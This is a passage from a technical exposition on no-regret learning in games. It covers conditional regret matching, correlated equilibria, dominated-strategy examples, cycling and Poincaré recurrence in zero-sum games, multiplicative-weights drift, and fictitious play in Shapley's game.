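Hart and Mas-Colell also give a version with a much shorter proof. Suppose the player froze his regrets and applied the switching rule over and over. He would move among his actions and, in the long run, spend some share $q(j)$ of the time on each. These shares form a stationary distribution, under which he enters each action as often as he leaves it:

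$$\sum_{k\ne j}q(k)\left[R^t(k,j)\right]^+=q(j)\sum_{k\ne j}\left[R^t(j,k)\right]^+.$$

In this version the player draws his next action directly from $q$. In the table above, Row sometimes leaves rock but never returns to it, so $q$ gives rock probability zero. The regrets between paper and scissors are 1 in both directions, so Row plays each with probability ½. With only two actions, this version is the same as ordinary regret matching.

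The proof has the same structure as the one for external regret. Fix what the others play in the next round and write $u(k)$ for what action $k$ earns against it. Weight the expected new conditional regrets by the current positive ones and collect the terms that contain each $u(j)$:

$$\sum_{j\ne k}\left[R^t(j,k)\right]^+q(j)\left[u(k)-u(j)\right]=\sum_j u(j)\Big(\sum_{k\ne j}q(k)\left[R^t(k,j)\right]^+-q(j)\sum_{k\ne j}\left[R^t(j,k)\right]^+\Big).$$

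By the definition of $q$, every bracket on the right is zero. The expected new regrets are therefore perpendicular to the current positive ones, as Blackwell's theorem requires, and the positive regrets shrink like $1/\sqrt t$. This is Hart and Mas-Colell's Theorem A. Because the calculation holds for any payoffs $u(k)$, the player's conditional regrets vanish whatever the others do. If all players use the rule, the empirical distribution of play approaches the set of correlated equilibria.

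The drawback is that the player has to solve a system of linear equations in every round. Foster and Vohra's 1997 procedure, the first known to reach correlated equilibrium, has a similar step. Each player best-replies to calibrated forecasts of the others' play, and Hart and Mas-Colell note that the system this procedure must solve grows as the game goes on.

Hartline describes a construction by Blum and Mansour that turns any rule with vanishing external regret into one with vanishing swap regret. The player runs one copy of the rule for each of his actions. Each copy proposes a mixed strategy, and the player draws his action from the stationary distribution of the matrix these proposals form. The copy for action $j$ then receives that round's payoffs multiplied by the probability of $j$. With exponential weights, $k$ actions, $n$ rounds and payoffs between 0 and $h$, expected swap regret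 per round is at most $2h\sqrt{k\ln k/n}$. For ten actions and 10,000 rounds, this bound is 9.6% of the payoff range, compared with 3% for external regret.

### Why the simpler rule can fail against a hostile opponent

A player who uses conditional regret matching will probably repeat his last action, and an opponent can exploit this. In matching pennies, if Column always shows the opposite of Row's previous coin, Row loses every round in which he repeats himself.

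Row's regrets cannot vanish. If they did, his switching probability would vanish too, so he would lose almost every round and average about −1. But one of the two faces always averages at least 0 in hindsight, so his regret would be about 1, a contradiction. With $\mu=3$, Row's regrets level off at 0.6, so he switches in a fifth of the rounds and averages −0.6. A larger $\mu$ makes him easier to predict and raises his regret.

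Column's trick does not work against a player who draws from the stationary distribution, because that player's last action has no special weight in the next draw.

To prove that regrets vanish when everybody uses the simpler rule, Hart and Mas-Colell divide time into blocks that are long but still short compared with the game so far. Around round one million, a block has about 400 rounds. The regrets hardly change during a block, so each player switches between actions with nearly fixed probabilities, and his moves are nearly independent of the others'.

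The perpendicularity condition then fails only by the difference between where a player is likely to be after $w$ moves and after $w+1$ moves. This difference shrinks like $1/\sqrt w$ because the player stays put a random number of times, so one extra move barely changes where the player is likely to be. In the coordination game without inertia, Row is at A after every even number of moves and at B after every odd number, so the difference never shrinks.

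This argument needs near-independence, which fails if Column reacts to Row's last coin. But according to Hart and Mas-Colell, Cahn extended the guarantee to opponents whose choices each depend only slightly on any single past choice of the player.

### Learning from one's own payoffs alone

Players who see only their own payoffs can estimate conditional regrets too. For what $k$ would have earned in the rounds when they played $j$, they use the rounds in which they did play $k$:

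$$\frac1t\Big[\sum_{\tau\le t:\;a_i^\tau=k}\frac{x_i^\tau(j)}{x_i^\tau(k)}\,u_i(a^\tau)-\sum_{\tau\le t:\;a_i^\tau=j}u_i(a^\tau)\Big].$$

The estimate weights each round in which the player chose $k$ by the ratio $x_i^\tau(j)/x_i^\tau(k)$, so a round in which he was three times as likely to choose $j$ counts three times. He plays $k$ with probability $x_i^\tau(k)$, and multiplying by the ratio gives $x_i^\tau(j)$, so the estimate is right on average. Hart and Mas-Colell, in *A Reinforcement Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, call this modified regret matching and prove that any limit point of the empirical distribution is a correlated equilibrium.

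### How little coarse correlated equilibrium rules out

Vanishing external regret is a much weaker condition. Equal weight on the three ties in rock-paper-scissors satisfies it without being a correlated equilibrium, an example that also appears in Sorin's *Dynamics in Games* (2021). The coarse condition adds the ⅓ gain from replacing rock with paper to the ⅓ loss from replacing scissors with paper, so the two cancel, even though the gain alone rules out a correlated equilibrium.

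Viossat and Zapechelnyuk go further and show that players can avoid regret while using only strictly dominated actions, meaning actions that earn less than some alternative whatever the others do. Their game is a coordination game between A and B in which each action has an inferior copy, A⁻ or B⁻. The copies work like the originals but cost a small penalty, here 0.1. The game is symmetric, and the table gives Row's payoffs:

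| | A | A⁻ | B | B⁻ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **A** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **A⁻** | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| **B** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **B⁻** | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Suppose the players alternate between (A⁻, A⁻) and (B⁻, B⁻). Each earns 0.9 per round. Always playing A would have earned 1 in half of the rounds and 0 in the other half, so the regret for A is $0.5-0.9=-0.4$. The regret for B is also −0.4, and for A⁻ and B⁻ it is −0.5. Both players use a dominated action in every round, yet every external regret is well below zero because their coordination earns them more than any fixed action would have.

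The conditional regret from A⁻ to A is positive, at $0.5\times0.1=0.05$. In general, a correlated equilibrium puts no weight on a strictly dominated action, because a player told to use it would gain by switching to the better one.

Some Hannan-consistent rules produce this record. For example, each player could alternate between A⁻ and B⁻ as long as the other does the same, and switch permanently to regret matching once the other deviates. This rule would bring a player's average regret to zero or below against any opponent, yet two players using it would play dominated actions forever.

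Regret matching itself avoids this problem. A always earns 0.1 more than A⁻, so its regret is always 0.1 higher. Once the largest regret is below 0.1, the regret for A⁻ is negative, and the player gives A⁻ probability zero as long as any regret is positive. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk point out that a regret-matching player who has a positive regret will always have one, because playing an action leaves its own total regret unchanged. When no regret is positive, they have the player repeat one fixed action.

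The problem can also occur without negative regrets. In another of their games, the two players' payoffs are always equal. Each gets 2 at (A, A), 0 at (B, B) and −2 at (C, C). Each gets 1 when one plays A and the other B, −1 for B and C, and −4 for A and C.

C is worse than B against every action, and once C is removed, B is worse than A, so only (A, A) survives, with a payoff of 2. Yet equal weight on (A, A), (B, B) and (C, C) is a coarse correlated equilibrium with an average payoff of 0. Always playing A would earn −⅓, always playing B 0, and always playing C −7/3, so the largest regret is zero. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk prove that two regret-matching players nevertheless reach (A, A) in this game. They also prove that such players reach the surviving outcome in every two-player game that can be solved by repeatedly eliminating strictly dominated actions.

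Boone and Mertikopoulos (2023), in *The Equivalence of Dynamic and Strategic Stability under Regularized Learning in Games*, use the dominated-copies game to argue that a regret guarantee can give play a "veneer of rational behavior" without the substance. In their account, vanishing regret implies a good deal about the record of play but much less about the strategies players use from day to day.

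### Why averages reach equilibrium in zero-sum games

In two-player zero-sum games, vanishing external regret is enough for a Nash equilibrium in one specific sense. Let $u$ be Row's payoff, so that Column's is $-u$. Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be the shares of rounds in which Row and Column played each of their own actions, and let $\bar u$ be Row's average payoff. The players' largest external regrets are

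$$r_1=\max_k u(k,z_2)-\bar u\qquad\text{and}\qquad r_2=\bar u-\min_l u(z_1,l).$$

Adding them cancels $\bar u$:

$$r_1+r_2=\max_k u(k,z_2)-\min_l u(z_1,l).$$

The right-hand side is the duality gap of the pair $(z_1,z_2)$. If both players' regrets vanish, so does the gap, and the frequencies approach the set of Nash equilibria. For two regret-matching players in rock-paper-scissors, the earlier bound gives an expected gap of at most 0.1 after 3,200 rounds.

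The same conclusion holds for the average strategies, because the difference between how often Row played an action and his average probability of playing it comes only from his random draws and goes to zero with probability one. When programs exchange whole mixed strategies and compute regrets from expected payoffs, the identity applies directly to the average strategies.

Average payoffs converge too. A zero-sum game has a value $v$, the average payoff that Row can guarantee and that Column can keep him from exceeding. Some reply to $z_2$ earns Row at least $v$, so $\bar u\ge v-r_1$. The same reasoning for Column gives $\bar u\le v+r_2$, so $\bar u$ converges to $v$ as the regrets vanish.

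The argument does not determine which actions occur together. If rock-paper-scissors players split their play equally among the three ties, their action frequencies and average payoffs match those of the Nash equilibrium, but their choices are perfectly correlated.

Even a correlated equilibrium of a zero-sum game can differ from every mixture of Nash equilibria. Sorin gives an example by Forges, with these payoffs for Row:

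| | Left | Centre | Right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Top** | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Middle** | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| **Bottom** | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The distribution that puts probability ⅓ on each of (Top, Left), (Top, Centre) and (Middle, Left) is a correlated equilibrium but not a mixture of Nash equilibria. In every Nash equilibrium, Row never plays Bottom, and plays Top at least half the time. Column never plays Right, and plays Left at least half the time. If a mixture of Nash equilibria never produces (Middle, Centre), then in each of those equilibria either Row always plays Top or Column always plays Left. The mixture therefore gives (Top, Left) probability at least ½, while the correlated equilibrium gives it probability ⅓.

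### Two-player potential games

A potential game has a single function of the players' actions, called the potential, that changes by exactly as much as a player's payoff whenever that player alone changes his action. The coordination game is an example, with the common payoff as its potential. In *Regret-Based Continuous-Time Dynamics* (2003), Hart and Mas-Colell proved that averages also reach the set of Nash equilibria in two-player potential games when both players use regret-based rules. The paper mostly treats time as continuous, which simplifies the proofs, but it also proves this result for separate rounds.

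Viossat and Zapechelnyuk found a shorter argument using fictitious play. When a player's largest regret is $\varepsilon$, every action with positive regret earns within $\varepsilon$ of the best reply to the other player's frequencies. So once regrets are small, regret matching chooses only near-best replies.

Consider the expected potential if both players drew independently from their own frequencies. In round $t$, each player's frequencies move by a fraction $1/t$ towards the action he plays, which is nearly a best reply. The expected potential therefore changes by roughly $1/t$ times the total that the players could gain by deviating, minus a small error. Since the potential is bounded and the sum of $1/t$ diverges, the possible gains cannot stay above any fixed positive number. The full proof must also show that the gains do not keep returning above such a number, and for this Viossat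 and Zapechelnyuk use existing results on continuous-time fictitious play.

The argument needs two players because with three or more, each player responds to the joint record of all the others' actions. Those actions can be correlated, in which case the players' separate frequencies do not fully describe what each player faces.

If the frequencies of play converge to a Nash equilibrium under regret matching, average payoffs converge to the equilibrium payoffs. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk point out that fictitious play lacks this property. In the coordination game, players using fictitious play can miscoordinate in every round while each chooses A and B equally often. Their frequencies then match the mixed equilibrium, but they each get 0 instead of its expected payoff of ½.

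### Why the record keeps leaving the correlated set

The main theorem guarantees that the empirical distribution approaches the set of correlated equilibria, but not that it enters the set. Hart and Mas-Colell observe that under conditional regret matching, the distribution either converges to a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium or is outside the set infinitely often.

Suppose that from some round on, the empirical distribution of play is always a correlated equilibrium. Then no player has a positive conditional regret, so nobody switches, and the players repeat one combination of actions forever. The empirical distribution converges to that combination. Since the set of correlated equilibria is closed, the combination is itself a correlated equilibrium, and a correlated equilibrium that puts all its probability on one combination is a pure Nash equilibrium.

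This rules out some attractive outcomes as limits. Sorin gives the following game, with Row's payoff first:

| | Left | Right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Top** | 2, 7 | 6, 6 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 0 | 7, 2 |

A mediator who picks (Top, Left), (Top, Right) or (Bottom, Right) with equal probability gives each player 5 on average. The total of 10 is higher than in any Nash equilibrium. The two pure equilibria each total 9, and the mixed one about 9.3. Disobeying any instruction strictly lowers a player's expected payoff, and the same is true for all distributions close enough to this one, so they are all correlated equilibria too. The empirical distribution can pass near the mediator's distribution but cannot converge to it. If it did, it would eventually stay in the set of correlated equilibria. The players would then stop switching and repeat a single combination, so the distribution would converge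 to that combination instead.

Matching pennies has no pure equilibrium. If both players use conditional regret matching, the empirical distribution of their play approaches the game's only correlated equilibrium, and with probability one they never stop switching actions.

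## Why play rotates around a mixed equilibrium

Players of matching pennies have to randomise, so they inevitably switch between actions. But their probabilities of choosing each action also keep changing, even when they learn from each other's exact mixed strategies rather than from randomly drawn actions.

### Indifference

At a mixed Nash equilibrium, every action a player uses earns him the same average payoff. If one earned more, he would gain by using it more often. For example, when Column shows heads half the time, Row averages 0 whatever he does. If Row drifts from showing heads half the time to showing it two thirds of the time, he loses nothing, so his own payoffs give him no reason to go back.

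The drift does matter to Column, who now averages −⅓ from heads and +⅓ from tails and therefore shifts towards tails. That gives Row a reason to shift towards tails as well. When Row is back at one half, Column is still showing mostly tails, so tails still pays Row more and he carries on past the equilibrium. The same thing then happens with the faces exchanged:

| Row favours | Column favours | Row shifts towards | Column shifts towards |
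| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| heads | heads | heads | tails |
| heads | tails | tails | tails |
| tails | tails | tails | heads |
| tails | heads | heads | heads |

Each line of the table leads to the next, and the last leads back to the first.

Row's equilibrium probability depends on Column's payoffs, not on his own. Suppose Row wins 3 instead of 1 when both coins show heads, and Column's payoffs stay the same. Row still mixes evenly in equilibrium, because that makes Column indifferent, but Column's probability of heads falls to one third. A player with an uncoupled rule doesn't know the payoffs that determine his own equilibrium probabilities.

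In a strict equilibrium, deviating lowers a player's payoff, which pushes the player back. If both players of the coordination game choose A and Row starts to play B now and then, Row immediately earns less. At the game's mixed equilibrium, Row is indifferent between A and B, so drifting towards A doesn't lower Row's payoff. But the drift makes A better for Column, and as Column plays A more, A becomes better for Row too, so play moves to (A, A) instead of rotating. Rotation requires both indifference and opposed interests.

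### Regret matching in continuous time

For regret matching the rotation follows from a short calculation. Suppose the players use expected payoffs in place of realised ones, a version that Viossat and Zapechelnyuk also analyse and that involves no chance. Let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities with which Row and Column show heads. One round changes the players' total regrets as follows:

| | Heads | Tails |
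| --- | --- | --- |
| **Row** | $2(1-p)(2q-1)$ | $-2p(2q-1)$ |
| **Column** | $-2(1-q)(2p-1)$ | $2q(2p-1)$ |

Let $a$ and $b$ be Row's total regrets for heads and tails, and $c$ and $d$ be Column's. As long as all four are positive, $p=a/(a+b)$ and $q=c/(c+d)$.

The change in each player's regrets is perpendicular to his current regrets, as in the proof of Hannan consistency. The changes in the four regrets also add up to zero. Heads and tails always earn opposite amounts, so the sum of a player's two regrets changes by −2 times his earnings, and the two players' earnings cancel.

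If the players adjust continuously instead of once per round, the points $(a,b)$ and $(c,d)$ always move at right angles to the lines joining them to the origin. Each point therefore stays on a circle, so $a^2+b^2$ and $c^2+d^2$ are constant. The sum $a+b+c+d$ is also constant. These three constraints on four numbers leave a curve, and the strategies move around it forever.

Suppose Row's regrets are $(2,1)$ and Column's are $(1,1)$. Row's regret vector has squared length 5, Column's has squared length 2, and the four regrets sum to 5. In continuous time, all three quantities stay constant. Whenever Column mixes evenly, his regrets are again $(1,1)$, so Row's must sum to 3 and can only be $(2,1)$ or $(1,2)$. Row's probability of heads swings between ⅔ and ⅓. By the same reasoning, Column's swings between about 0.71 and 0.29.

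These loops never shrink towards the centre. If a player's two positive regrets have a fixed length (the square root of the sum of their squares), their sum is largest when they are equal, and it is then $\sqrt2$ times the length. The total regret is therefore at most $\sqrt2$ times the sum of the two players' lengths, with equality only when both players mix evenly. In the example, the total stays at 5 and the maximum stays at about 5.16, so the players can never reach the even mixture.

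Gradient descent, another regularised rule, behaves in nearly the same way. In matching pennies, each player's probability of heads is one half plus a multiple of the difference between what heads and tails would have earned so far, cut off at 0 and 1. Bailey and Piliouras (2019), in *Multi-Agent Learning in Network Zero-Sum Games is a Hamiltonian System*, compare this to a mass on a spring, with one player's strategy as the position and the other's as the momentum. The spring's energy corresponds to the squared distance from equilibrium, which stays constant as the strategies move in a circle.

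### One round at a time

Real rounds are not tiny. A step at right angles to the regret vector, if it has any size, ends slightly further from the origin than it began. Row's squared length grows in each round by

$$4(2q-1)^2\left[p^2+(1-p)^2\right],$$

and Column's by the same expression with $p$ and $q$ exchanged. The total is still fixed. Starting from the same regrets:

| Round | Row's regrets | Column's regrets | $p$ | $q$ | Squared lengths |
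| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2, 1 | 1, 1 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 5, 2 |
| 2 | 2, 1 | 2/3, 4/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 5, 2.22 |
| 3 | 16/9, 13/9 | 2/9, 14/9 | 16/29 | 1/8 | 5.25, 2.47 |
| 4 | 1.11, 2.27 | 0.04, 1.58 | 0.33 | 0.03 | 6.38, 2.50 |
| 5 | −0.17, 2.89 | 0.71, 1.56 | 0 | 0.31 | 8.40, 2.96 |

The total is 5 in every row, but its maximum rises from 5.16 in round 1 to 5.27, 5.46 and 5.81 in rounds 2 to 4. The total is 3% below the maximum in round 1 and 14% below it in round 4, so the players are spiralling away from the even mixture.

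The spiral must eventually reach the edge, where one of the regrets is zero. The shortfall never decreases, so at least one player always stays some minimum distance from one half, and the squared lengths grow by at least a fixed amount per round. But four positive numbers that add to 5 cannot have squares that add to more than 25, so the regrets cannot all stay positive. In this example, Row's regret for heads reaches zero after four rounds. From then on $p$ is no longer $a/(a+b)$, and the derivation does not apply.

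Larger regrets slow the spiral because the amount that regrets change each round depends only on the players' current strategies. If we multiply the starting regrets by 100, each loop takes about 100 times as many rounds and drifts outward about a hundredth as far. Over a few loops, the motion then looks almost the same as in continuous time.

Players with no history would start not from the regrets in this example but from four zeros, and since the total never changes, their four regrets can never all be positive. If both players show heads in round 1, and a player with no positive regret repeats his last action, Row shows heads in rounds 1 to 3, favours tails in rounds 4 to 12, and favours heads again in rounds 13 to 26. Much of the time, at least one player uses a single face with certainty. The largest total regret is 2 after round 6, 3.5 after round 11 and 4.7 after round 21. Play still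 cycles, staying longer and longer at each corner.

The clipped variant RM+ raises negative total regrets to zero after every round. While all the regrets are positive, it is identical to regret matching, so the derivation covers it too. Clipping can also push the sum of the regrets above zero even for players who start without a history. *Last-Iterate Convergence Properties of Regret Matching Algorithms in Games* (Cai, Farina and colleagues, 2023) reports simulations in which RM+ does not settle.

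All of this assumes that the players update simultaneously. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the order of updates can matter for a variant of RM+ that adds half of the latest round's regrets to the totals before choosing. In one of their zero-sum games, this variant converges to an equilibrium if the players update in turn, but its duality gap stays above a fixed positive level if they update simultaneously.

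### Poincaré recurrence

Similar behaviour occurs in zero-sum games with more actions than matching pennies. *Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) analyses regularised learning in continuous time, in any two-player zero-sum game with an interior equilibrium, which is one where both players use all their actions. It proves that from almost every starting point, play returns infinitely often as close as one likes to where it began, a property called Poincaré recurrence. This holds even if the players use different regularisers.

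Let $y_i$ be the list of player $i$'s scores, the total payoff each of his actions would have earned, and let $h_i$ be $-v$ in the earlier notation. At every moment he picks the mixed strategy $x_i$ that maximises $\langle y_i,x_i\rangle-h_i(x_i)$, where $\langle y_i,x_i\rangle$ is the sum of the products of matching entries. Let $h_i^*(y_i)$ be the maximum. The proof has three steps.

The first is a conserved quantity. For an interior equilibrium $x^*$, define

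$$G=\sum_i\left[h_i^*(y_i)-\langle y_i,x_i^*\rangle\right].$$

As the scores grow, $G$ changes at the rate

$$\left[u_1(x_1,x_2)-u_1(x_1^*,x_2)\right]+\left[u_2(x_1,x_2)-u_2(x_1,x_2^*)\right].$$

In a zero-sum game, $u_1(x_1,x_2)$ and $u_2(x_1,x_2)$ cancel. The other two terms, $u_1(x_1^*,x_2)$ and $u_2(x_1,x_2^*)$, cancel because of indifference. If Row plays $x_1^*$, every action of Column's yields the value of the game, so $u_1(x_1^*,x_2)$ always equals that value. Likewise, $u_2(x_1,x_2^*)$ always equals minus the value. So $G$ never changes.

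For multiplicative weights in matching pennies, this means that

$$p(1-p)\,q(1-q)$$

is constant. It equals 1/16 at equilibrium and is smaller everywhere else. From $(2/3,1/2)$ it is 1/18, and each probability swings between ⅓ and ⅔.

The second step is to show that the motion preserves volume. Mertikopoulos and colleagues track the differences between a player's scores, because only these affect the player's strategy. How fast the differences change depends on what the other players do, not on the player's own strategy. By Liouville's formula, a cloud of starting points in the space of score differences may then stretch and bend, but its volume stays the same.

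The third step is to show that the score differences stay bounded. If any of them grew without limit, $G$ would too, but $G$ is constant.

Poincaré proved in 1890, in his work on the three-body problem, that a motion that preserves volume and stays bounded is recurrent. The motion carries a small ball of starting points to a new image after each unit of time. These images all have the same volume and lie in one bounded region, so they can't all be separate, and two of them must overlap. Running time backwards from that overlap shows that the original ball overlaps one of its own later images.

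*From Darwin to Poincaré and von Neumann* (Boone and Piliouras, 2019) includes a picture that shows both the stretching and the constant volume. The game is rock-paper-scissors in a single population whose members play each other. The share playing each action evolves by the replicator equation, the continuous-time form of multiplicative weights. A small square of starting points stretches into a long spiral because points on different loops go round at different speeds, but its area stays the same. Every loop closes exactly in this game. With more actions, the theorem guarantees only that play comes back close to its start.

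Recurrence requires an interior equilibrium. Mertikopoulos and colleagues show that without one, $G$ falls until the players almost never choose the actions that no equilibrium uses. Play then keeps moving among the remaining actions. It converges to a single point only if the game's only equilibrium is pure.

Recurrence also holds in networks of players in which each pair plays a zero-sum game. *No-regret learning in harmonic games* (2024) extends it to harmonic games, in which the players' gains and losses from unilaterally switching actions balance out at every combination of actions.

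These theorems cover continuous-time relatives of regret matching, including multiplicative weights and gradient descent, but not regret matching itself. The volume-preservation step fails for regrets because a regret also includes what the player has earned, so his own strategy affects how his regrets change. In matching pennies the loops still close because there are enough conserved quantities. In larger games, the recurrence of these related dynamics is a reason to expect that regret matching will keep moving too, but does not prove it.

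### Multiplicative weights drifts to the boundary

Like regret matching, multiplicative weights follows closed loops in continuous time but not in discrete rounds. If the players see each other's mixed strategies, start at $(2/3,1/2)$ and use a fixed step size $\varepsilon=1/4$, the product $p(1-p)q(1-q)$ falls from 0.0556 to 0.0552 and then to 0.0548, moving away from its equilibrium value of 0.0625.

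In the space of scores, the closed loops lie on surfaces that enclose convex regions. In each round the players take a straight step along the surface's tangent. A tangent to a convex region lies outside it, so each step ends on a surface further out.

*Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games* (Bailey and Piliouras, 2018) shows that in zero-sum games with an interior equilibrium, the strategies move away from equilibrium and towards the boundary, where some probability is zero. The result also holds for decreasing step sizes and has versions for other regularisers. *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games* (Cheung, 2018) independently shows the same for fixed step sizes. It proves that the conserved quantity grows in every round by at least a quarter of a variance term, which measures how much the actions in use differ in what they earn.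 This term is zero only at equilibrium. While play is away from both the equilibrium and the boundary, the growth has a positive minimum, so play cannot stay there forever. For any positive threshold, there is a round after which at least one probability is below it in every round.

With a smaller step size $\varepsilon$, the discrete rule follows the continuous one for longer, but it still drifts outward because its errors all point that way and add up. Cheung concludes that recurrence fails for every constant step size he considers, up to ¼ with payoffs between −1 and 1.

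Play that comes near the boundary need not stay there. Cheung shows that if a two-player game has a unique, fully mixed equilibrium and $\varepsilon$ is small, at least two probabilities fall below any given threshold and then recover above a fixed level infinitely often. *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) proves that in almost all zero-sum games, play does not stay within a moderate range of the equilibrium, though its main theorem does not cover rock-paper-scissors.

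### Random draws make it worse

The analysis so far assumes that players see each other's probabilities. In an ordinary repeated game they see only the actions drawn from those probabilities, and this randomness alone is enough to keep a player's own probabilities changing.

Suppose Column plays the equilibrium strategy, flipping a fair coin in every round, while Row uses regret matching with realised payoffs. Let $D$ be the number of heads Column has shown minus the number of tails, and let $E$ be Row's total earnings. Row's total regrets are $D-E$ for heads and $-D-E$ for tails. Whenever $|D|$ is larger than $|E|$, exactly one of these is positive, so Row plays that face with certainty.

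Both $D$ and $E$ change by +1 or −1 with equal probability in each round. If Row's probability settled at one half, his own coins would become fair too, and $D$ and $E$ would vary almost independently with the same spread. So $|D|$ would exceed $|E|$ about half the time, and Row would play a single face in about half of all late rounds. This contradicts the assumption that his probability settled at one half.

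Muthukumar, Phade and Sahai (2020), in *On the Impossibility of Convergence of Mixed Strategies with Optimal No-Regret Learning*, prove a similar result for a broad class of rules in two-by-two games whose only equilibrium is fully mixed. These rules keep total regret within a multiple of $\sqrt t$ and respond only to the frequencies of the opponent's actions. Within a given round, they always respond in the same direction to an increase in the frequency of a given action. Regret matching is outside this class because it also uses the player's own earnings.

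Muthukumar and colleagues consider an opponent who mixes at equilibrium for a long time and then plays heads for a small multiple of $\sqrt t$ rounds. A player who doesn't respond strongly will end up with too much regret, so any rule with the best possible regret guarantee has to react substantially to an imbalance of order $\sqrt t$. But fair coins also produce imbalances of that size, and the player cannot tell these from a change of strategy. The paper concludes that two such players cannot converge to the equilibrium with probability one. It extends the result to "optimistic" rules, which give extra weight to recent rounds, although some of these rules do converge when the players see each other's probabilities.

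Any player who wants both a strong regret guarantee and steady play faces the same trade-off. A rule that adjusts slowly would be less sensitive to noise, but its regret would shrink more slowly against an opponent who really has changed.

*The Impact of Uncertainty on Regularized Learning in Games* (Cauvin, Legacci and Mertikopoulos, 2025) adds continual random shocks to the payoffs in the continuous-time model. The shocks destroy the closed loops. In a zero-sum game with an interior equilibrium, play takes finite time to leave any region that stays away from the boundary, but infinitely long on average to return. In any game, play can converge only to pure Nash equilibria, so in matching pennies, which has none, it does not converge. These results hold for noise of any size.

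*Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion for discrete rounds and sampled actions. It reports that equilibrium repels the strategies themselves, even though their time averages approach approximate equilibria.

### Why the motion leaves no regret

Constant motion and vanishing regret are compatible because regret only limits sums over time. Continuous multiplicative weights shows this exactly. Under this rule, the growth rate of $p$ equals the payoff from heads minus the player's average payoff. Adding up over time, Row's total regret for heads up to time $t$ is

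$$\ln p(t)-\ln p(0).$$

After each full loop $p$ is back where it started, so the total regret for both heads and tails is zero. During a loop it can be positive, but on the loop from $(2/3,1/2)$ it never exceeds $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, so average regret at time $t$ is at most $(\ln 2)/t$. Mertikopoulos and colleagues prove a bound of this kind for every regularised rule in their model, whatever the opponents do.

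The duality gap of the current strategies in matching pennies is $|2p-1|+|2q-1|$. On the same loop, it keeps moving between ⅓ and 0.48 and does not shrink over time. A player could nearly always gain by changing strategy if the other's strategy stayed fixed, even though neither player has any regret over the whole history.

Continuous regret matching works the same way. The regrets themselves go round in a loop, so their totals stay bounded and their averages vanish.

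When the game is played in discrete rounds, total regret grows because play spirals outward. The usual bound for multiplicative weights with a fixed step $\varepsilon$ allows an average regret of up to $2\varepsilon$ however long the game lasts. In *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games*, Bailey and Piliouras (2019) proved a much better result for gradient descent with a fixed step in two-by-two zero-sum games with a fully mixed equilibrium. Total regret grows only like $\sqrt T$, and the average strategies converge to the exact equilibrium. The current strategies still spiral outward, and after finitely many rounds the players never both mix again.

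The proof bounds the regret by tracking the spiral of the scores, which keep moving after the probabilities have reached 0 or 1. Each trip around the equilibrium moves the scores outward by a roughly constant amount and takes time proportional to their distance from it. So the first $k$ trips take about $k^2$ rounds, and $T$ rounds contain only about $\sqrt T$ trips.

A player adds to the regret bound only in rounds when his strategy changes. His strategy changes in a limited number of rounds on each trip, however long the trip is, because he repeats one face the rest of the time. Each trip therefore adds at most a constant to the bound, which gives the $\sqrt T$. The regret-matching players above who started from zero regrets show the same pattern, with longer stays at the corners and slowly growing totals, though the theorem does not cover their rule.

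Play can rotate even when it passes a stricter test than regret, one that lets a player choose a different replacement for each mixed strategy he has used. On a loop in matching pennies, Row passes through each value of $p$ twice, once with Column favouring heads and once with Column favouring tails by the same margin. Column's probability of heads averages one half over those two moments, so Row has nothing to gain from a replacement. *Evolutionary Dynamics and Φ-Regret Minimization in Games* (2021) proves that players have nothing to gain from such replacements under replicator dynamics in almost all two-by-two games whose only equilibrium is fully mixed.

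Row could exploit the order of events. If he noticed that Column always moves towards tails while Row favours heads, he could work out which half of the loop he was on and play the better face. But no fixed action or fixed replacement uses that information, so neither kind of regret measures the loss.

Returning near the starting point also does not guarantee that average strategies converge to the equilibrium. *Online Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games* (Fiez, Sim and colleagues, 2021) studies zero-sum games whose payoffs change periodically while the equilibrium stays fixed. Continuous-time regularised learners are still recurrent in these games, but their average strategies may not converge to the equilibrium. When the payoffs of a zero-sum game don't change, the averages converge because their duality gap equals the sum of the players' regrets. That identity fails outside zero-sum games,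 and in Shapley's game the averages cycle as well.

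## Shapley's game, where the averages cycle too

In a two-player zero-sum game, the players' average strategies converge to equilibrium even when their play cycles. In other games the averages can cycle too. Shapley (1964), in *Some Topics in Two-Person Games*, gave the first example. It disproved the conjecture that fictitious play, in which each player best-replies to the frequencies of the other's past actions, always leads to equilibrium.

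### The game and its six steps

Each player picks a number from 1 to 3. Row's payoff comes first:

| | Column: 1 | Column: 2 | Column: 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Row: 1** | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Row: 2** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Row: 3** | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Row wins by matching Column's number, and Column wins by choosing the number just below Row's, counting 3 as below 1. In the remaining three cells nobody wins, so the players compete over who wins but both want to avoid those cells. Shapley suspected that fictitious play fails only in games that combine competition with a shared interest. In the only Nash equilibrium, both players mix evenly over the three numbers, and each averages a payoff of ⅓.

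Suppose both players start with 1. Row wins, so Column switches to 3 and starts winning. Row keeps playing 1 until he has seen enough 3s, then switches to 3. Play continues through (3, 2), (2, 2) and (2, 1) and returns to (1, 1). At every step one player wins, and the loser is the next to switch. The table shows how many rounds each step lasts if players break ties by repeating their last action.

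| Row, Column | First lap | Second lap | Third lap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 29 | 315 |
| 1, 3 | 2 | 44 | 463 |
| 3, 3 | 4 | 66 | 680 |
| 3, 2 | 7 | 98 | 998 |
| 2, 2 | 12 | 145 | 1,464 |
| 2, 1 | 19 | 214 | 2,147 |

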